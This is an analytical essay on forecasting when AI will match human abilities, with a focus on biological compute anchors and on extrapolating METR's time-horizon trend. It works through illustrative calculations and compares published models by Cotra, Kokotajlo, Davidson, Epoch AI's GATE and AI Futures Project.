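Second, a forecast of "a few decades" isn't wrong just because earlier forecasters said the same. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and cited Platt's law in the same speech. If that happens in 2040, he will have been 17 years too early, but much closer than the many people who didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. Karnofsky made the same defense of Moravec, whose date of 2010 looks impressive to someone who expects transformative AI around the middle of this century. This defense depends on Karnofsky's own expectations, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks AI is centuries away.

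A better way to test for Platt's law is to apply the method as if it were twenty years earlier. The forecast date should stay roughly the same if the method measures something real, but move twenty years earlier if the forecaster is only picking a number that sounds respectable. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character claims that Cotra's method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too.

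The allowance for inefficient machine learning, which Schneider-Joseph criticised in Astral Codex Ten, is probably wrong. Making the same allowance in 2000 and in 2020 gives results that differ by a factor of about 250. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, a difference of that size moves the forecast date by a little over four years.

If everything else stayed the same, a forecast made in 2000 would have given a date about four years earlier than one made in 2020. This four-year gap is a real fault, but it is far smaller than the twenty years that Platt's law implies. The law is a good reason to distrust the choice of inputs, but only a weak reason to reject the method.

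### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) devised a way to test whether the top of Cotra's range is higher than it needs to be. He imagines that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asks what developers would have built by the end of 2020. DeepMind used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, so in this scenario it could have used 10³⁵.

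Cotra started with an imagined AI system and asked how much compute it would take. Kokotajlo fixes the compute and asks what people could do with it, which makes it easier to notice cheaper routes that nobody has costed. He describes five projects:

- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain. It trains on all of the roughly 30,000 games in the Steam online store, which takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.
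- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that has learned from the world's text, audio and video. Many copies of it break large tasks into small ones, do them and combine the results.
- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra put the cost of this at 10⁴¹ FLOP, so developers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. They could start with large-brained land animals, for example, and breed them for intelligence.
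- **Skunkworks** designs machines such as rocket engines. It tests a thousand variations of each design in a very detailed simulation and repeats this for a thousand generations.
- **Neuromorph** starts with a scan of a human brain and fills in the missing details at random. Developers simulate 100,000 such brains for a year each, keep the ones that learn best, and repeat this 100,000 times.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that something in this world would be transformative, or 99% if he ignored other people's opinions and factors he might have missed. Cotra gave only about a 50% chance that transformative AI would need 10³⁵ FLOP or less with 2020 methods.

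In a footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he calculates how the forecast changes for someone who gives 10³⁵ FLOP an 80% chance of being enough, instead of Cotra's 50%. That person has to multiply all of Cotra's probabilities below 10³⁵ FLOP by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Her cumulative probability of 30% then becomes 48%, almost the median. Her model reaches 30% shortly after 2040 and 50% shortly after 2050, so the forecast moves about ten years earlier.

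Someone who was certain that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough could ignore the long-horizon and evolution anchors. If effective compute started at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew 10.7-fold a year, the latest date would move from 2037 to 2032. With 3.6-fold growth, it would move from 2052 to 2042.

In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to Neuromorph by asking why nobody had done it with *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, if it could succeed with a human brain. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time. Kokotajlo answered that a worm may be harder to imitate per neuron because its genes, unlike human genes, can specify every neuron individually. Shah replied that even if it were 100 times harder, the cost would be only $300.

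Shah seems to be right about Neuromorph, which Kokotajlo himself considered the least likely of the five systems to succeed. For the other four, Kokotajlo mostly described how developers would train each system and left readers to conclude that it would be transformative. When a reviewer raised this weakness, he agreed that he could have done much more to argue for that conclusion. Nobody knows, for example, what a search of 50,000 generations would find.

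He later also suggested that even a trillion times more compute could be too little, because language models might stop improving with scale, as an older kind of network called the LSTM arguably had. He put the chance of this happening within the first six of the twelve orders of magnitude at about 20%. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, developers passed the sixth around the end of 2025, and by Alexander's account the scaling laws mostly held. Transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, which is evidence against the lowest estimates. Nobody has tested the other six orders of magnitude, and whether 10³⁵ FLOP is enough depends on them.

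### Averaging the anchors

Alexander defended Cotra's weighted average in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Critics replied in 2026 that this makes the forecast look sounder than it is. Averaging makes sense when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing. For example, if someone multiplies five guesses, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. Averaging also makes sense when a forecaster doesn't know which of several situations is real but can estimate each reasonably well.

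Combining estimates helps only if each one is connected to what the forecaster wants to know. Averaging can reduce small errors in estimates of the same quantity, but it can't correct for an estimate that measures something else. The critics thought the evolution anchor was a sign of this problem. Almost all of its computation took place in nematodes, whose nervous systems had little to do with how people became intelligent. If Cotra's method could produce that anchor, they argued, we should also be suspicious of the anchors that look more reasonable. A plausible estimate doesn't become more reliable because one doubtful estimate is higher and another is lower.

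Alexander partly answers this by pointing out that Cotra reported a median, which depends only on how much weight lies on each side of it. If she had put the evolution anchor at 10⁶⁰ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, her median would have barely changed. But she chose the weights by judgement, and they determine how far the high and low anchors offset each other. Moving the evolution anchor's 10% to the lifetime anchor would make the forecast earlier, and the biological evidence behind the anchors doesn't settle whether she should.

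The objection is also much stronger against including the figure in a weighted average than against using it as an upper bound. The bound holds whether or not nematodes contributed to human intelligence, as long as 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to produce it. But when Cotra gives this anchor a weight of 10% in a forecast, she treats it as a guess at how much computation AI will need. That makes the forecast later, even though the figure was appealing as a bound because it is probably far too high.

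### What a bound does to a forecast

Suppose two forecasters hear an argument that transformative AI will arrive by 2060, and both think there is a 60% chance that the argument is sound. Someone who is 90% sure of each of its five premises would arrive at about that figure. If the argument is sound, the forecasters should remove the probability they gave to dates after 2060 and scale up the rest until it adds to 100%. If it isn't, we assume they keep their original forecasts. Each forecaster's new forecast is the average of these two, with weights of 60% and 40%.

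The first forecaster, Ann, originally gave 10% to dates up to 2035 and 20% to the next 25 years. For dates up to 2035, her new probability is:

0.6 × (10% / 30%) + 0.4 × 10% = 24%

The second forecaster, Ben, already expected AI to arrive soon. This table shows both forecasts before and after they hear the argument:

| Arrival of transformative AI | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
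|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 10% | 24% | 60% | 62% |
| 2036 to 2060 | 20% | 48% | 35% | 36% |
| 2061 to 2100 | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| After 2100 or never | 50% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

Ann's median forecast moves from 2100 to about 2049, if she spreads her probability evenly within each period. But she learns nothing about when before 2060 AI will arrive, so she still thinks it is twice as likely to arrive between 2036 and 2060 as by 2035. To change that ratio, she would need a different kind of evidence, such as measurements of how quickly AI is improving.

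Ben's forecast hardly changes, because he had given only 5% to dates after 2060. A bound is uninformative to anyone who already gives almost no weight to dates beyond it, however good the argument for it is. Karnofsky said something similar about the anchors in Cotra's report, which he used to try to persuade people who felt that transformative AI was nowhere close. He didn't think the report gave people any reason to change their minds if they had independent reasons to expect transformative AI soon. Yudkowsky had such reasons, which may be part of why he found the report so useless.

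Using the bound as a median is a mistake. Ann would then give 50% to dates after 2060, when the argument supports only 28%, and her median would be about 11 years too late. Ben's error would be much larger. He would cut his probability of AI by 2060 from 95% to 50%, even though the argument is that AI will probably arrive by then.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander explains why Yudkowsky expected earlier dates than Cotra did. Yudkowsky argued that deep learning would either succeed sooner than she thought or be so slow that researchers would have decades to find something better, and that either case would lead to an earlier date than the one she calculated. AI also matched people before the bound's date on all four tasks where we can compare the dates.

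Cotra knew about this problem. She expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near future, say by 2025, because data, testing and regulation would take time even if developers could afford the compute. She expected it to underestimate the chance for dates as distant as 2075, because somebody would probably have found a completely different route by then. She judged that these and other distortions roughly balanced, and treated her median as a central estimate. That was reasonable in 2020, but it meant her median was no longer a cautious upper bound and its accuracy depended on the errors cancelling. They didn't, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

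By 2026 most dates in the debate fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so a bound of 2060 gives most of the people in it very little information. The faster growth rates tighten the bound, since developers could then reach even the evolution anchor by about 2042. That matters to anyone who gives a lot of weight to the late 2040s. But the earlier date also leaves less time to solve problems other than compute. Karnofsky's confidence in 2060 came partly from developers having 40 years to solve them, and a bound of 2042 leaves about 16 years from 2026.

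## Combining the bound with trend data

A forecaster can combine the upper bound with measurements of how fast AI is improving to narrow down when AI will match human performance. Forecasters disagree about which of the two deserves more weight.

### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Erdil thinks that people who extrapolate from present abilities tend to picture future AI as a better version of the AI they already have. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that programmers would have to write procedures for every situation a computer might face. Deep learning soon made this unnecessary. Between 2012 and 2019 the leading systems mostly learned to predict answers from examples, so economists began to describe AI as a source of cheap predictions. Chatbots and image generators then made that description out of date too.

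Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks, and cost savings of about 15% on each raise output by about 0.7%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate of what slightly better language models would add, but he expects the AI of the 2030s to do many tasks that AI couldn't do at all in 2024.

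AI test scores don't rise in a straight line. In March 2025, there were no good tests of robotics or remote work, and AI would have scored very badly on any such test. A straight line drawn through such scores might not reach human level for decades or centuries.

For these tasks he prefers to start from the brain. Since he thinks developers mostly lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, he estimates how soon they will find one, using his limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP on evolution's search:

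1. Developers have already spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total without finding such an algorithm.
2. The amount they need is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that total and 10⁴⁵.
3. The total will grow about 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude, by 2030.
4. Starting from 10³⁰, this covers 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success.
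5. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

Erdil adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

His estimate is less sensitive to the limits of the range than it may seem. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 16% before the halving, and lowering the top to 10⁴¹ gives 27%. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that developers can make a discovery by using enough compute, as evolution did, and nobody has measured how much closer another tenfold increase in compute brings them to one.

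The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they look. Frey and Osborne were wrong about what kind of task AI would learn, but they weren't extrapolating a measured trend. Their mistake is a good reason not to assume that future AI will resemble today's, but it gives us little reason to ignore a trend that has held for years. In its forecast *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, judges that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone.

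A forecaster who relied on the brain in 2016 would also have had trouble predicting which abilities AI would gain first. The brain was equally good evidence that a machine could write software and that a machine could fold laundry. AI now writes a great deal of software but still folds laundry badly. Erdil explains the difference by the supply of data and the history of evolution, not by the brain's resources.

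His argument still seems right for robotics. It has become less relevant to software, where AI is now competent enough for forecasters to measure its progress, because he accepts that extrapolation often works better in that situation.

### What METR measures

A trend gives a forecaster a starting point and a rate of progress. To get a date, the forecaster also needs a level of performance that counts as matching people, which the trend doesn't include.

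METR's time horizon is the most widely used example. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length reflects how hard a task is for people, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

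METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, reports faster progress for recent models, with a doubling about every 3.5 months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) used a doubling time of four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland used 4.5.

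If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches a task of L hours after:

months = d × log₂(L / h)

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The table starts from 16 hours in that month. It shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours):

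| Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour task | Months to a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 12 | 24 |
| 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 7 months | 24 | 49 |

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months, it would reach one month by about July 2027 and one year by about September 2028.

These dates are for something much narrower than human parity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like contractors on their first day. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, and might finish a "month-long" task in much less than a month.

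An AI with a 50% success rate may also fail at some tasks every time it tries them. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which was a little over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer couldn't fix the consistent failures by asking it to try again.

The starting point is uncertain too, because the best models have reached the limit of the test. If the true horizon in May 2026 was 32 hours, every date in the four-month row comes four months earlier. When METR added Mythos Preview, it had not published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Longer tasks are also expensive to build and time. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when it would matter most whether the trend was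 speeding up.

### Where is the finishing line?

Nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace people, even in programming. AI Futures Project asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the choice between them moves the forecast date by nearly three and a half years.

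In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his own requirement for fully automated coding from three years to one. That change alone makes the date predicted by a simple extrapolation about six months earlier. The revision may be sensible, but he made it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of the trend.

A test with a human score may not solve this problem, even though the score provides a finishing line. One example is GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the effects on the economy remained small. The tasks were realistic, but they still had to be clean enough to grade.

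Forecasters can use the brain as an endpoint that covers everything people do, including the messy parts of a job that tests leave out. But that endpoint is measured in FLOP and is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The trend is precise, but it has no particular endpoint.

### An illustrative forecast

The following forecast is only an illustration of how to use both kinds of evidence. It starts with a range for the effective compute needed to train human-level AI, from 10²⁴ FLOP (the lifetime estimate) to 10³⁶ FLOP. All the figures assume algorithms as efficient as those of 2026. The forecaster has no good reason to prefer one part of the range, so each of its 12 orders of magnitude gets the same probability.

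Developers have already trained models with the amounts of compute at the bottom of the range. If the largest training run grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, it reached about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. AI still doesn't match people at everything, so the forecaster rules out amounts below 10²⁷ and spreads the probability over the remaining nine orders of magnitude. The lifetime estimate could still be right, because someone may find an algorithm that learns as well as a child, but the forecaster would count that as a sudden jump in effective compute.

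The median is now 10³¹·⁵ FLOP, 4.5 orders of magnitude away. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will reach the median in 4.4 years. If algorithms stopped improving and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would need 8.1 years.

This version makes the forecaster certain that AI will match people once developers reach 10³⁶ FLOP, which takes under nine years at the faster rate. A shortage of data, the law or a missing idea could easily prevent that. If the forecaster reserves 20% of the probability for obstacles that more compute doesn't remove, only 80% is left to spread across the range. The median then moves to 62.5% (50/80) of the way through the range, or 5.6 orders of magnitude away.

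Some published models use about 10³⁶ FLOP as a central estimate, so a cautious forecaster might extend the top of the range to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the evolution estimate.

| Range still open | Reserved for other obstacles | Median at 10.7-fold growth | Median at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ | None | 4.4 years | 8.1 years |
| 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ | 20% | 5.5 years | 10.1 years |
| 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ | None | 6.8 years | 12.6 years |
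| 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ | 20% | 8.5 years | 15.7 years |

Counting from October 2026, the median dates range from early 2031 to mid-2042. The later dates in the faster column are probably too early, because physical compute is unlikely to keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2030.

The trend forecast of September 2028 for year-long software tasks is consistent with a median of 2031 or later for everything people do. The forecaster can compare the two by converting the trend's date into compute. At 10.7-fold annual growth, compute increases by 2.4 orders of magnitude in 28 months, so the trend implies that year-long software tasks take about 10²⁹·⁴ FLOP.

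A forecaster who thinks that human-level AI must at least be able to do those tasks should now remove everything below 10²⁹·⁴. With the top at 10³⁶ and nothing reserved, the median moves from 4.4 years to 5.5. The trend makes the forecast later, even though the horizon is growing fast, because it indicates that a model with 10²⁸ or 10²⁹ FLOP will probably fall short of human parity. Someone who thinks that AI able to do year-long software tasks would quickly automate the rest of AI research should instead give more weight to dates soon after 2028.

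### How published models join the two

Davidson's model, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), is the closest to Cotra's and keeps her whole distribution for the training compute that human-level AI needs. His best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much training compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do the first 20%, weighted by economic value, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

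He then asked how long developers would take to cross this gap of four orders of magnitude. A simple calculation with human researchers alone gave eight years, at an average of half an order of magnitude a year. Modelling investment more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years. Assuming that AI would do a growing share of the research cut it to five. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was three years.

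His median of 2043 for human-level AI was ten years earlier than Cotra's. The difference came from higher spending, help from AI in research, and the chance that developers could automate the last tasks sooner by running AI systems on huge amounts of compute.

The 20% mark makes a brain-based estimate easier to check. If full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency and the gap between the 20% mark and full automation is four orders of magnitude, AI should be able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP. If recent growth rates continue, developers will reach that level in about late 2028. If AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks well before then, 10³⁶ is probably too high, or the gap is wider than Davidson thought. If it still can't by 2030, the estimate is probably too low.

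Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, also relies on the brain. It takes its central training requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP from Cotra, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. For the compute needed to run the hardest tasks, it starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, and raises this to 10²⁴ because the brain is very efficient.

Automation in the model stays at 10% of tasks until training compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Each further tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points, so AI can do 55% of tasks at 10³³·⁵ FLOP and 100% at 10³⁶·⁵. *GATE* sets the starting point partly from studies of which jobs AI could soon affect, so it uses trend evidence for the beginning of automation and the brain for the end. It does not treat data as a separate limit. AI Futures Project reports that the model's median settings give human-level AI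 in 2034.

The AI Futures Model drops the brain-based requirement. Its creators think that test results are now better evidence of how much effective compute AI needs. They extend METR's trend to the horizon they think an automated coder would need, and use this to set the requirement. They keep Cotra's idea that effective compute drives progress, and adjust the trend for three things that a straight extrapolation misses:

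- Growth in compute, money and researchers will probably slow.
- AI will do more of the research, which will speed progress up.
- Later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones. An AI that could outperform people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a steady exponential never gets there.

The third adjustment has a large effect. Replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential, while keeping the rest of Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, delayed the forecast date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. Also using a four-month doubling time moved the date to 2030.

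By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the compute required, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on the revenue of AI companies.

The change in the group's forecast is a reason not to treat any of these dates as precise. Its previous model, which also extended METR's trend, predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The new model predicted one in about 2032, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. The group says these modelling changes affected its views more than the new data did.

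A much simpler model gives a similar answer for a broader goal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found two main sources of uncertainty: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. Because of the second, forecasters who drop the brain-based estimate still have to guess how much effective compute is needed to reach the goal.

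| Model | What it keeps from the brain | What sets the finishing line |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cotra's full distribution of training compute | The brain, with a checkpoint at 20% of tasks |
| *GATE* | Cotra's central estimate and range, and Carlsmith's running compute | The brain |
| AI Futures Model | Only the idea that effective compute drives progress | The time horizon its creators think a coder needs |

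### Counting growth only once

METR's trend already includes the effects of bigger training runs, better algorithms and everything else developers did to improve their models. A forecaster who extends it and then moves the date earlier because compute is growing counts that growth twice.

To avoid this, the forecaster can extend the horizon by date and leave compute out, or work out how much effective compute each doubling takes and then forecast compute. The second method is more work, but it lets the forecaster allow for a slowdown. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the horizon doubles three times a year, each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute. If growth later slows to 3.6-fold a year, a doubling takes 7.4 months instead of four, and year-long software tasks are 52 months away instead of 28.

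It is just as easy to make a mistake with units. Cotra stated her requirements for the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is worth about 7 × 10²⁹ at 2020 efficiency. Suppose the range in the illustration, up to 10³⁶ FLOP, had been for 2020 algorithms. There are three ways to handle the six years of progress:

| Method | Median at 10.7-fold growth |
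|---|---|
| Convert either the requirement or today's largest run | 3.0 years |
| Convert neither | 4.4 years |
| Convert both | 1.6 years |

Only the first is correct. *GATE* may have made the second mistake. It measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, but its explanation of the 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP requirement, which comes from Cotra, doesn't mention converting that figure from 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the conversion would lower the requirement to about 10³⁴ FLOP, and the model would give an earlier date.

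AI assistance with research can cause a similar problem. It may already account for some of the faster growth since 2024, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then adds the full benefit of AI assistance may count part of that benefit twice.

Two forecasts that use the same growth rate are not independent evidence about that rate. If effective compute grows more slowly than expected, the brain-based date and the trend-based date will both be too early, and averaging them won't correct the error.

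### How much weight to give each

For a task such as writing self-contained software, which has a long, clean series of measurements, forecasters should take the date from the trend. The brain bound adds little, because nobody needs an existence proof for something AI already does well. The main question is how far ahead to extend the trend. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The seven-month doubling goes back to 2019, but the faster one goes back only to 2024, so by this rule the faster rate would probably hold only until about 2028.

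If the horizon doubles every four months for two years and every seven months after that, AI reaches year-long software tasks in about 31 months, compared with 28 if the four-month doubling continues. The same slowdown would delay a milestone many doublings further away by much more. Kokotajlo expected the trend to slow. He thought it had been fast since 2024 because of a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and that developers couldn't keep expanding this so quickly once it made up most of their training compute. The slowdown hadn't appeared by April 2026.

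For the many tasks with only short-run or indirect data, borrowing the growth rate from a similar task is probably safer than borrowing the level. Epoch AI reports that time horizons for using a computer visually, with a screen and mouse, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but have grown at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. If that ratio still holds, a 16-hour horizon for software corresponds to 10 to 24 minutes for computer use. Reaching two hours would take another 14 to 22 months at the same growth rate.

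An Epoch AI researcher had a task of about that length: copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude struggled even to copy the text, and ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would do the task unaided by mid-2028. His date is slightly later than the calculation suggests, which is reasonable because he wanted a result good enough to publish.

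He also forecast when AI could write one of the newsletter's articles, although he found no trend to extend. He noted that AI writing had improved a lot, but that AI companies earn more from code and find it hard to measure good prose. He gave a 50% chance that AI could write such an article by late 2028 or early 2029. That was about a year later than his date for rebuilding *GATE*'s web page, where he could use METR's trend, even though he found the web page harder to do himself.

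Much of robotics has no good trend data. A forecaster there has to rely on the human brain as proof that the task is possible, and should then look at whatever is in shortest supply. For household robots this is experience, so the hours they spend handling varied objects, and how much they learn from each hour, would be a better basis for a date than compute. Until someone has measured both for several years, the forecast should be very wide, and the share reserved for obstacles other than compute should be well above 20%.

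If the date of a bound passes without parity, that is evidence that something other than compute is missing, so the forecaster shouldn't simply move the date a few years later. In the illustration with 20% reserved for other obstacles, suppose effective compute passes the midpoint of the open range and AI still doesn't match people. That rules out half of the 80% spread over the range, leaving 40% for the rest of the range and 20% for other obstacles, so the chance that compute isn't the problem rises from 20% to a third. If compute passes 90% of the range without parity, that chance rises to more than 70%.

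Developers could already afford the brain-based amount of training compute for household manipulation in 2021, so another tenfold increase in compute should change the forecast for that task very little. A cheap way to collect experience should change it a lot.
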